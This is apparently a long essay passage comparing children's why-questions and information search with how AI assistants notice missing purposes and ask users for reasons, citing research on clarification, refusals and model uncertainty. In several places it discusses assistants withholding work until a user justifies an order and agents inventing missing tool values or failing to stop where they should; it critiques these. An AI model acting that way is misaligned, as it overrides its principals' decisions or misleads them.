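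Despite these figures, the children did adapt their questions to how likely each reason was. For some players all ten reasons were equally likely, while for others two reasons each explained 10 out of 40 late arrivals and four explained only one each. Guessing a single reason is more likely to succeed in the uneven case, and players of all ages asked fewer broad questions there (26% of questions, against 41% when the reasons were equally likely). Age made no detectable difference to the size of this shift, or to how many questions the players needed to find the answer.

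Children were worse than young adults at choosing which single reason to test. Among players of the uneven version who opened with a specific guess, 88% of the young adults tried one of the most likely reasons, compared with fewer than half of the children. A favourite guess among the children was that the man had to drop his children off at school, so Ruggeri and Lombrozo suspect that the young players relied on their own experience instead of the frequencies on the cards.

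Children also have difficulty knowing when to stop asking questions. In *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues had players ask questions to find out which category of things, such as owls, birds or animals in general, existed on an imaginary planet. In at least one of three rounds, 83% of seven-year-olds, 70% of ten-year-olds and 52% of adults kept asking after their questions had left only one possible answer.

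Young children might do badly at such games because putting a question into words is hard. In *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, Chai, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility by letting 67 children aged four to six point at pictures instead of asking questions. The experimenter sorted 16 cards showing animals and plants into groups and asked the children to name each group. The children then pointed to one card at a time to learn whether that animal or plant lived on a particular planet. They gave up a token for each choice and could exchange leftover tokens for stickers.

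The children took 10.75 choices on average to give the right answer. A computer program that picked cards at random needed 7.44, and one that always made the best choice needed 4.44. The comparison with the random program is a little unfair, because the program stopped as soon as only one answer was left, while more than three quarters of the children continued past that point at least once. The children had made only 6.28 choices by that point, so they were choosing better than at random.

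Chai and colleagues also report that the children matched the best program when uninformative choices are left out of the count. The random program did nearly as well on the same count (4.61 choices against the children's 4.03), so the match is limited evidence of skill.

Language is only part of the problem. Chai and colleagues cite studies in which four-year-olds asked about whole categories when they had help with the wording, and five-year-olds could pick the more informative of two questions someone else had written. But even when children didn't have to speak, they still made a great many choices that gave them no new information.

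Young children may keep poor track of what they do and don't know. That would explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from the envelope game, where children of about the same age settled on an answer too early. Chai and colleagues offer it as one explanation for the unnecessary choices. Others are that children enjoy having a guess confirmed, or that they liked playing with the experimenter and didn't much care about efficiency. Whatever the reason, asking many questions is poor evidence that someone has noticed what is missing.

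More recent work has found a much smaller gap between children's questions and adults'. Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis (2025), in *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, showed 98 children aged five to ten and 36 adults three cartoon monsters with clouds over some of their heads and legs. To work out what was hidden, players could ask one question per round, which could be yes-or-no or any other question with a one-word answer. In the first of two studies, children's questions had an average expected information gain of 1.06 bits and adults' 1.16, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .053). Both averages were far below the 3.71 bits that perfect questions would have gained.

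The comparison covers only usable questions. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the children's responses and about an eighth of the adults' as invalid or ambiguous, and 11 of the 98 children contributed no usable question. Children also repeated an earlier question pattern more often, on 41% of the occasions when they could, compared with 24% for adults. This is a reasonable way to save effort, and both groups' questions suited the particular monsters on the screen better than chance would predict. The result still suggests that children who manage to ask a usable question can ask one about as informative as an adult's.

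But the instructions had already said that the monsters differed in their heads and legs, and had given four sample questions. Liquin and colleagues note that their task can't show how people work out which features are worth knowing about. For someone with an incomplete instruction, working that out is most of the difficulty. The Italian children likewise had all ten reasons in front of them.

Because these games allow only yes-or-no questions, they also rule out the most useful question, "Why was he late?", which would end the game at once. Outside the laboratory, people can ask why, and the answer can be a reason they had never thought of. An assistant that has thought only of a full drive could ask the manager a series of efficient yes-or-no questions about disk space and never hear about the interviewees.

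## Asking for a reason and challenging an order

People use why-questions in two ways. They ask explanatory why-questions to learn the cause or purpose of something that both sides accept, and argumentative why-questions to have the other person justify a claim or an order. An assistant that asks a manager "Why do you want the recordings deleted?" may only be trying to find out what to do with the backups, but the manager may reasonably hear an objection.

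*Investigating children's Why-questions* (Bova and Arcidiacono, 2013) quotes the philosopher Douglas Walton, who distinguishes arguments from explanations by their purpose. People give an argument to get listeners to accept something doubtful or unsettled, and an explanation to help them understand something they already accept as fact. "Why is the drive full?" normally calls for an explanation, since anyone can see that it is full. A question about an order is harder to classify, because nothing has happened yet that needs explaining. The assistant's question is a request for explanation only if the assistant and the person giving the order both take it for granted that the recordings will be deleted.

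### Why-questions at the dinner table

Bova and Arcidiacono counted how often children use each kind. Ten well-off families, five in Rome and five around Lugano in Switzerland, filmed 30 of their own dinners. The recordings contained 51 why-questions from 13 children aged three to seven. If parent and child disagreed about the matter, the researchers classed the question as argumentative, and otherwise as explanatory. By this test, 40 questions were explanatory and 11 argumentative. (That is about three why-questions an hour, far below Chouinard's rate, but she also counted how-questions.)

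One boy asked his father why it wasn't raining, which is clearly an explanatory question. Another boy's mother told him that his laughter was getting on her nerves, and he asked why. Bova and Arcidiacono call his question a challenging move but still class it as explanatory, because he didn't dispute that she was annoyed. His mother answered that she found the laughter stupid, so she may not have heard the question as explanatory.

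The argumentative questions that they describe in detail all came after a parent said no. One girl wanted to leave the table, for example, and another wanted to leave some pasta. Five-year-old Gabriele was using a lemon to rub the colour off a drawing when his mother took the lemon away. He asked for it back, and she refused. When he asked why not, she said she needed the lemons. He asked why again, she told him that his father wanted a good salad that day, and he said OK.

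His mother's first answer added little to her refusal, but her second gave a purpose, and Gabriele accepted it. He was resisting her, but he also found out what the lemons were for. Bova and Arcidiacono likewise conclude that children want to know something when they ask either kind of question. Eleven questions from prosperous families are too few to show how often children in general challenge orders.

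Children can also ask why to put off taking a side. Bova (2011), in *Functions of "Why" Questions asked by children in family conversations*, describes children who ask for a parent's reasons and wait to hear them before they accept or doubt what the parent has prescribed. In Bova and Arcidiacono's later study, a four-year-old announced that he was going to take a pill, and his mother told him he couldn't. He asked why not, without offering an argument of his own, and she explained that adults' medicine makes children ill. Bova and Arcidiacono point out that a child who waits for a reason isn't necessarily deciding whether to obey.

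The boy's mother could keep the pills from him whatever he thought of her answer. An assistant is in a different position because it carries out the order itself. When it waits for a reason, the work stops until the manager gives one.

### Who may ask whom

Communities differ in whether a child may ask an adult for reasons. *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe, 2013) analysed observations from 1978 and 1979 of 96 children aged three and five. The children were Garifuna in Belize, Logoli in Kenya, Newars in Nepal and Samoans in American Samoa. Information-seeking questions made up 10% of what they said, compared with 13% for the four American children in Chouinard's recordings. The difference was not significant. But only 12 of their 269 questions (4.5%) were requests for an explanation, none of them from Logoli children, compared with about 24% of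 the American children's questions.

Gauvain and her colleagues suggest two reasons. Asking an adult why could seem insolent in these communities, where most mothers told interviewers that children should be obedient and respectful. Children who work alongside adults can also see what most things are for, so they may have little need to ask. The data can't separate these explanations. The researchers note that only two of the twelve questions went to a parent, but parents received only 27% of all the children's questions, so one would expect about three. The comparison also depends on four American children.

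A study by Concha Delgado-Gaitan, which Gauvain and her colleagues cite, found that Mexican American parents welcomed their children's questions about school but considered questions about family routines defiant. The unwelcome questions were about matters that the parents were used to deciding.

The evidence on social class is weaker. In the recordings that Kurkul and Corriveau analysed, middle-class children asked 684 questions and poorer children 388, but about 12% of the questions in both groups were about causes. The poorer children asked fewer questions of every kind and were not especially reluctant to ask why. Corriveau also found class differences in how parents answer and how children follow up. *Answering the Endless 'Why?'* (2018), a profile of her by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, mentions norms about questioning authority as one possible reason for these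 differences.

*Young Children's Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms* reports that, in a US preschool, questions made up a larger share of what children said to adults than of what they said to each other. The children seem to have treated adults as knowledgeable and open to questions. But the people who give an AI assistant orders differ in what they think a subordinate may ask, so some managers may find it conscientious when the assistant asks why, and others may find it impertinent.

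### Acting on a purpose without asking

Children can work out what a request is for before they start asking why. In *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) had an adult ask for an object in words that could mean either of two things, one right in front of her and one across the room. The infants took her to mean the distant one, which she would need help to fetch. When her hands were occupied and she would have had trouble getting either, they chose the distant object much less often.

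Three-year-olds will even go against the words of a request. In *When kids know better* (Martin and Olson, 2013), an experimenter asked children for one of two objects, such as a cup "so that I can pour some water". BPS Research Digest (2013), a psychology news site, reports that 19 children handed over the requested object in 97.4% of trials when it worked. When she asked for a broken one, such as a cup with a hole, they did so in only 31.6% of trials and otherwise gave her the working one. The children weren't simply choosing intact objects, because they tended to hand over whatever she asked for when she wanted objects to throw away. They also gave her the broken cup when she wanted to cut a circle in play dough, for which the hole didn't matter.

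The children didn't have to ask why, because the experimenter had already told them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a helper can use a purpose than that it can guess one. *The practical other* describes a harder test, in which children heard that a puppet was very hungry. They had an apple and a strange inedible object in front of them, and the puppet asked for the "heku", a word they didn't know. Most five-year-olds handed over the apple, but younger children still chose the strange object. The paper attributes the younger children's choice to their difficulty in seeing one thing under two names. The children in this test also had to connect the hunger with the request themselves, whereas Martin and Olson's experimenter had made the connection for the children.

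Children will override a request only to a limited extent. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, five-year-olds who knew that chocolate would make someone sick gave fruit snacks instead, but not carrots. Presumably they thought that a person who wants chocolate might settle for fruit snacks.

Children also expect other people to help in this way. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, told children aged three to twelve about a character who unknowingly asks for a broken cup. When the character wanted to drink from it, 48 of 71 children predicted that the helper would hand over a good cup. When the character only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 predicted this. But when the two characters were enemies, 75 of 120 children expected the helper to follow the request literally and hand over the broken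 cup, even though the character wanted to drink from it.

If an assistant knows why the manager wants the recordings gone, it can do what the three-year-olds did and serve that purpose instead of following the exact words of the instruction. If it doesn't know the purpose, it has no good grounds for departing from the wording.

### Whether a user owes a reason

The manager has the right to delete the company's recordings and shouldn't normally have to persuade the assistant first. If the assistant treats the order as unsettled until it hears a good reason, it is claiming part of a decision that belongs to the manager.

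A reason can also be more private than the instruction. Someone who asks an assistant to cancel an order for a cot may have lost a pregnancy. The assistant can cancel the order without knowing this, and being asked why could be very painful. In the manager's case, a truthful answer reveals something about the interviewees, who have just asked the company to keep less information about them.

In a survey reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 58% of participants said they bring personal questions to AI because it feels less judgmental than asking a person, although more mentioned convenience. People interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) also felt less pressure with AI, and some were glad they could ask it a lot of questions without annoying anyone. But these findings are about people questioning an AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how people feel when an AI questions them.

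There seems to be no published study of how users react when an assistant asks for their reasons. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), where 8 of 10 participants preferred a health assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. People probably expect questions when they describe a symptom, and they don't have to justify wanting to know what is wrong. Early versions of this assistant assumed that people wanted to know the cause of their symptoms, but many wanted to know how to manage a condition and had to prompt it further. An assistant can therefore ask questions that users welcome and still misunderstand why they want an answer.

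But an assistant sometimes needs to know the reason for a request to carry it out properly, as with the manager's backups, or to judge whether to carry it out. Suppose the recordings are of job interviews and a rejected candidate is suing the company. Deleting them could destroy evidence, so the assistant would have good grounds for an argumentative question, even though the manager's words would be the same.

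Research on potentially harmful requests has often treated refusal as the alternative to helping. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see refusals, sorts responses into full compliance and four kinds of refusal: a flat no, a no with an explanation, an offer of something safer, and a deliberately vague answer. Asking what the request is for fits none of these categories. Some newer work allows for such a question. The grading instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) appear to accept a clarifying question as an appropriate response to a request with ambiguous intent. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to ask one targeted question if the user's intent is unclear and would determine whether the model should answer, refuse or redirect. The prompts tell it not to ask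 when the request is clearly safe or clearly harmful.

According to one paper's title, the standing instructions in a system prompt affect a model's general leaning towards one response more than its ability to tell cases apart. Asking a question could in principle improve that ability by adding new information, but only if the answer is useful.

### What an unverifiable reason is worth

A manager who is deleting files to destroy evidence will probably say, if asked why, that the drive is full. If an honest manager would give the same reason, the answer doesn't help the assistant tell them apart. Asking then takes some of an honest user's time and privacy, and a dishonest user can get past the question with a one-sentence lie.

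The assistant can sometimes check part of a story, such as how much space is left on the drive. But a half-empty drive doesn't prove that the manager is lying, since next week's recordings may need the room.

An unverified reason is usually good enough for deciding how to carry out a task, because a user who lies about it gets a worse result. If a manager asks an assistant to delete data because a drive is full, when the real reason is that someone withdrew consent, the assistant will leave backups that also needed to be deleted. An unverified reason is much weaker evidence about whether to do the task at all, because lying may be how the user gets the help.

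In a survey in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), respondents disagreed about whether a model should answer when it can't verify the stated purpose, such as when someone asks about common gaslighting tactics and says they want to know whether they are being manipulated. An assistant could write an answer that serves little beyond that purpose, such as a list of warning signs and advice on where to find support. That would be less useful to a manipulator than a set of techniques.

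That won't work for every subject. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper about models that refuse to help people get around unjust rules, treats knowledge as a separate case, dangerous in itself, if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different context. Even a true reason is then little help in deciding whether to answer, because it doesn't limit what anyone can do with the answer.

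### Asking without demanding a justification

The wording of a why-question affects whether the user hears a request for a reason or a challenge. Research on refusals gives some idea of what to avoid. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a refusal that treats the request as a sign that something is wrong with the user can be about as judgmental as open disapproval, and may provoke the user to argue. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants viewed refusals less negatively when the AI explained them, except those who didn't much mind being left without a definite answer. Users may also respond better to a why-question if the assistant says why it is asking, although neither study tested that.

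The table gives four ways to put the question to the manager. Its second column is an untested judgement about how each would come across.

| The assistant's wording | What the manager is likely to hear |
|---|---|
| Why is it necessary to delete these? | The assistant won't delete them without a good reason |
| Why do you want these deleted? | The assistant is curious, or it objects |
| Is this to free up space, or for something else? It affects what I do with the backups. | The assistant will delete them and wants to do it properly |
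| Does every copy have to go? You don't need to tell me why. | The assistant needs an instruction and will leave the reason alone |

The third wording suggests a likely purpose but leaves room for one the assistant hasn't thought of. The fourth suits a manager with a confidential reason, who can just say yes instead of explaining why, but the assistant doesn't learn the purpose.

An assistant can also show that it accepts the order by first doing the part that the answer won't affect. If it deletes the recordings in the folder and then asks about the backups, the manager is unlikely to take the question as resistance. But by then it is too late to object, so an assistant that knows about the lawsuit should state its concern openly before deleting anything: "One of these people is suing the company. Should I keep the recordings for now?" The manager can respond to that directly, which would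 be difficult if the assistant had asked about disk space instead.

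## Whether assistants notice missing information, and how they compare with children

An assistant has to notice that it needs to ask a question before it can word one tactfully. Language models report that something is unclear far more often when told to check than when simply answering.

### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were labeled ambiguous in the source dataset. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models had to answer each question, and in another they had to say whether it was ambiguous.

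Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, the ten models requested clarification only 0.2% to 4.9% of the time, even counting replies that also gave an answer. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't show this in their answers.

It seems generous to say the models know when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous, and 65% of the questions rewritten to spell out a single reading. GPT-4 called nearly everything clear, so it was right about 94% of the clear questions and 15% of the ambiguous ones. The average of each model's accuracy on clear questions and on ambiguous ones was between 51% and 62%, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of the questions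 counted as false alarms may really be ambiguous, since annotators can overlook a reading too. Still, if a model calls most questions ambiguous, its user learns very little about any particular one.

There is also an ordinary reason why the models asked so little, which is that Su and Cardie had told them to answer. (They mainly blame training that rewards answers over questions.)

Assistants often look things up before they reply, so Su and Cardie repeated both tests with passages from Wikipedia. The passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from asking for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judging test, eight of the ten models recognised more of the clear questions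 with the passages, but six recognised fewer of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie suggest that the models take a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether the question has several answers. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it opens the manager's folder and finds last year's recordings, all dated. Because it has found everything the order mentions, it may assume the order is complete.

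The researchers also sorted the ambiguities into types, such as an unstated time, a shared name or an unclear scope. Models identified shared names as the cause of ambiguity more often than people did, and unclear scope less often. None of the named types is a missing purpose, so the study gives only indirect evidence about causal gaps.

### Asking, assuming and carrying on

Most of those ten models are old, and answering a trivia question is a small task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with sources. The researchers first studied how three junior academics reworded their queries after a disappointing answer. The academics had most often left out the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer. The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test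 queries.

The table shows how the agents responded when every removable detail was gone. Each range covers three sets of queries.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

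DR Tulu's low rate of asking isn't very surprising, because the public version tested can't hold a conversation of several turns. The last column is more striking. The labels took account of the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their reports, so an agent that raised the gap in its reasoning but left it out of its report would probably have counted as noticing.

With everything removed, the reports' scores for meeting the original need fell by between 26% and 65%. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not have noticed the problem. One query asked about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug against bleeding, for patients who had just had their tonsils out. When the query didn't mention the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

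In three of four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing missing. The researchers think the agents may have noticed mainly the worse gaps, which would make stating an assumption look worse than it is. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of stating assumptions, because nobody was there to correct them.

Preferences are probably the closest thing in this study to a purpose. When only a preference was missing, no agent asked in more than 2.1% of runs. But the missing preferences usually did little harm, so not asking may often have been right.

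Newer models ask more questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on jobs in a web browser, such as booking a stay or comparing products. A simulated user, which is a language model playing a person, gave each agent its instructions and answered its questions. The simulated users rephrased each task in the words of, say, a retired person or a busy manager, and often left out a requirement.

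On tasks that only involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model reached 5%. On tasks that changed something, such as sending an offer, those two asked in about half of the runs and the others in 3% to 40%. Much of the asking on these tasks happened when the user wanted to review something first. Agents asked in 78% of those runs, mostly for confirmation, and in 16% of the runs where the user told them to act.

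Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. As with young children, the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of what it has noticed.

The same caution applies to figures from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder, it shows that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether Claude Code stopped in the right places. Other tests suggest that agents often fail to stop where they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several, including one in which agents that lacked a value for a tool request tended to make one up, and another in which ten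 models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as the conversation went on.

### Measuring doubt by sampling

A developer who wants an assistant to ask at the right moment needs some measure of how unsure it is about the person's intent. One method is to give the model the same prompt ten times and compare the replies. Language models write with some randomness, so the replies may differ, and the amount they differ gives some indication of how unsure the model is.

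Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025) applies this to intent. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then play the user and answer it, several times over. It groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they are spread, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose the manager's assistant imagines ten replies to "What is the deletion for?" If five are about disk space and five about withdrawn consent, the entropy is 1 bit, as much uncertainty as a coin toss. If nine are about disk space, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if all ten are, it is zero. The assistant asks when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

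The result depends on how the reasons are grouped. Counting "the drive is full", "I'm tidying up" and "we need room for next week" as three separate reasons would make the assistant look very unsure, even though it would leave the backups alone in every case. *What Is a Clarification?* has a useful rule, which is to treat two clarifications as the same if they lead to the same answer. For an agent, that would mean grouping reasons by what it would do in response.

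### When every sample shares the same mistake

The entropy is zero for ten imagined replies about disk space, and it would also be zero for ten replies from an assistant that had read the IT department's message and knew the drive was full. The measure can't distinguish an assistant that knows the purpose from one that has only thought of a possible purpose.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model can interpret an ambiguous question the same way each time, so its sampled answers agree and its uncertainty appears low. For one fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it simply got wrong.

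Sometimes a model doesn't notice that a question is ambiguous because it knows only one of the answers. *What Is a Clarification?* gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only the later film has no basis for asking which film is meant. The paper uses "world ambiguity" for the number of correct answers a question allows and "model ambiguity" for the number a particular model can give. Larger models gave more of the correct answers, but even the best model tested fell well short of the full number.

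The paper's own method, CIRCLECLAR, searches more actively. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer, then has it rewrite the question for each one so that only that answer would be correct. The model answers each rewritten question afresh, and the method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. CIRCLECLAR recovered the available answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, it is designed to look for readings the model can already reach.

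Unlike the model that doesn't know the 1967 film, the manager's assistant has read about people withdrawing consent, as any current assistant has, and could explain what a company must then delete. It may still give a full drive as its first answer every time, because that is the more common reason. Asking it to list every plausible reason, including unlikely ones, is more likely to reveal the consent problem than repeatedly sampling its first answer.

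Another way to catch a shared mistake is to ask a different model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five small models on ten tasks. When a model kept repeating one answer, the other models tended to disagree with it more if it was wrong. This should help catch errors particular to one model. It would help less with the manager's order, since models trained on much the same text will probably all suggest disk space.

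### Asking a model how sure it is

A developer can also have the model explicitly rate its own uncertainty. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with a puzzle. A person could see a target pattern of four pieces and described them one at a time to an AI, which had to pick each piece out of 24. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had each model estimate how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

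As the instructions became vaguer, the models' errors rose from 0% to 77%, and their stated doubt rose too. With the most detailed instructions, they were about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely pieces, and with the vaguest, among sixteen. But when the set contained pieces easily confused with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while stated doubt barely changed.

So the models responded much more to how vague an instruction sounded than to how many things it might fit. They may therefore miss the ambiguity in the manager's order, which sounds definite but fits at least two purposes. The models also made little use of the doubt they did have, asking for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of turns and otherwise mostly placing a piece.

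Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether an expression of doubt would help people spot the AI's mistakes. They had 210 people read recorded exchanges and judge whether the AI had placed the right piece. When people read only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the messages described the piece precisely, and the researchers added a note of doubt to placements they knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

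A real assistant can only estimate which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers used the model's own stated doubt to decide where to attach the same note, people paid attention to the note but made no better decisions, because the model too often expressed doubt about the wrong moves. An assistant that used an equally poor signal to decide when to ask why would presumably interrupt its user over trifles and still miss the withdrawn consent.

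### From children to assistants

Children's why-questions look like a good model for an assistant to copy. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Children ask why when something clashes with what they expect about causes.
2. Their questions fill gaps that matter.
3. An instruction can leave an assistant with the same kind of gap.
4. The assistant has a usable signal of that gap.
5. So it should ask why when it gets the signal.

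Surprise prompts children to look for causes, but they also ask about things that don't surprise them, and they overlook gaps in instructions that sound normal. The manager's order sounds normal too, so surprise alone is a poor guide to when an assistant should ask why.

Children's why-questions clearly fill gaps that matter to the children themselves, who ask again when they don't get an explanation. But the studies of these questions don't measure whether children do anything better after getting one.

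*PersonaCUABench* tests assistants more directly, with mixed results. When an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out, it then met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks, but in only 10 of 33 on information tasks. Agents met the same information requirements 61% of the time when the original instruction stated them. Among the runs that scored worse than the original instruction, Li and colleagues attributed only 17% to missing information alone. In 60%, the agent used what the user had said but still got something wrong, and it is not obvious that asking about the user's purpose would have prevented this.

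The assistant's gap is only partly like the child's. Both lack a reason, but the child usually lacks a general fact about the world, such as what heat does to butter, which almost any adult can supply. The assistant already has the general facts and can list a dozen reasons for deleting recordings. It doesn't know which of them applies to this manager this week, and perhaps only the manager does.

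Because an assistant knows the common purposes, it needs to ask why far less often than a child does. If someone asks it to shorten a letter, or to move a meeting that clashes with a flight, asking why would be silly. But the same knowledge gives it a sensible explanation for nearly everything, which makes it easy to stop too soon, as the children with the light boxes did.

The evidence is weakest on whether models have a signal they could use to detect missing information. Models asked to judge ambiguity too often flag clear questions as ambiguous, their sampled answers can agree and still be wrong, and the doubt they state depends more on vague wording than on competing possibilities. None of these experiments removed an instruction's purpose while keeping its wording clear, so nobody has shown that any of these measures would detect a causal gap. The measures might work less well there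 than on ambiguous questions, because the wording gives no hint that anything is missing, or they might work better if the model had to consider purposes explicitly, which these tests didn't require.

### Who the question is for

Even a good signal would not by itself mean that the assistant should ask. Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask the user at least one question before acting, on the same tasks as before. With the rephrased requests, the average share of requirements it met barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original instructions for action tasks, which were already complete, five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success.

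The simulated users were partly responsible. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year was meant and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. Real people might invent less, although they too can answer an unexpected question carelessly. The experiment is a fair argument against always asking, but it provides much less evidence about an assistant that asks only when it has good grounds.

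A child also asks why in order to learn, and remembers the answer. A parent who explains once why butter melts has taught the child something that also applies to ice cream and candles, and teaching is part of a parent's job. An assistant asks in order to serve the person it is asking. The manager's answer settles one deletion and may not be useful again unless the assistant remembers it and receives a similar order.

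Questions and mistakes also have different consequences for assistants than for children. A parent can ignore a child's question without much harm, and often does. The manager handed over the job to stop thinking about it, so even a short question takes some of the attention the assistant was supposed to save. A child who settles for a wrong explanation of melting butter comes to no harm, but an assistant with a wrong explanation of the order leaves recordings undeleted after the company has told people they are gone. An assistant therefore has less reason than a child to ask out of idle curiosity, and more reason to ask when a mistake would be serious.

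### Children and models side by side

Direct comparisons of children and language models might show whether children's habits would suit a model, but few exist. Researchers have more often compared children with adults, or adults with models. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), both children and adults were sensitive to how much control they had when they intervened to find out what causes what. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares adults with language models to find out which of them benefit from exploring actively. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) gave people and models the same open-ended task and concluded that the models think too fast to explore well. Exploring also differs from asking, because a player can learn about a light box or a game by trying things, while an assistant has to get a manager's reasons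 from the manager.

At present, only the errors of children and models can be compared, and these are fairly similar. Five-year-olds given an ambiguous clue moved the doll to an envelope instead of waiting, and models given a vague instruction place a puzzle piece instead of asking. Both also show some sign of doubt that they don't act on, such as a child's pause or a model's spread of probabilities. The causes are probably different. Markman thought her first-graders hadn't worked through the steps, whereas a language model's training favours giving an answer.

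Seeing the steps carried out and having a complete version to compare with helped the children, and may still help an assistant. An assistant could provide both for itself before it deletes anything. It could list what should be left on the drive if the manager needs space, then list what should be left if somebody has withdrawn consent, and compare the two. The recordings would be missing from both lists, but the backups, the transcripts and the clip in the training presentation would be only on the first. That difference would give the assistant a reason to ask even if the order didn't seem strange and the assistant didn't feel unsure.

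## What a reason tells an assistant that a detail does not

Once the assistant knows that the backups, the transcripts and the clip are in doubt, it can ask the manager about each one, or ask once what the deletion is for. Researchers use the term preference elicitation for learning what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. In most of its methods, people choose between options or fill in a detail. The argument for asking for a reason is that one purpose can settle many details and may still apply to the next instruction.

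### One purpose, several details

Suppose the assistant has three details to settle: whether to keep the backups, whether to keep the transcripts and whether to log the deletion. The answers can combine in eight ways, but a manager who needs space wants only one combination, with the backups and transcripts kept and no log. A manager whose interviewees have withdrawn consent wants the backups and transcripts deleted, and a log to show that the files are gone. If those are the only possible purposes, the assistant can ask why instead of asking about each detail.

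A single question about the backups also settles all three details, if the assistant knows how they go together. A manager who wants to keep the backups must be short of space, and the assistant can work out the other two answers from that. Asking why is more useful only when there are more possible purposes than one detail can distinguish. The table adds a third purpose, complying with a company rule that allows staff to keep recordings for one year but doesn't mention transcripts.

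| Purpose | Keep the backups? | Keep the transcripts? | Log the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up space | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respect withdrawn consent | No | No | Yes |
| Follow the one-year rule | No | Yes | Yes |

If the manager says to delete the backups, the assistant still doesn't know what to do with the transcripts. Knowing the reason would settle all three details, and the clip as well.

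Asking why is no use for a detail that the purpose leaves open. Knowing that people have withdrawn consent, for example, doesn't help the assistant choose between a spreadsheet and a text file for the log. Two managers with the same purpose could easily want different formats, so the assistant should ask about the format directly or pick one.

A reason settles a detail only if the assistant knows other relevant facts. Suppose it is told to delete interview recordings because the interviewees withdrew their consent. To decide what to do with the transcripts, it has to know whether the withdrawal covers them too. If the interviewees agreed that the company could keep anonymous transcripts, an assistant that knows only the reason will delete too much.

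### Reasons that apply again

If the manager later orders the assistant to delete last year's focus groups, the one-year rule still applies, and the drive may still be full. Withdrawn consent doesn't carry over in the same way, because particular people withdrew it.

Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, give some idea of how often reasons last, although they studied what people like to read and look at. They asked 23 people at a software company to pick three favourites from 12 articles and three from 12 images, then to give their reasons and say whether each reason was part of a more general interest. Lasting interests, such as cooking, came up in 94% of the responses about articles and 64% of those about images. Passing reactions and plans for the future came up in 56% of the responses about articles and 91% of those about images.

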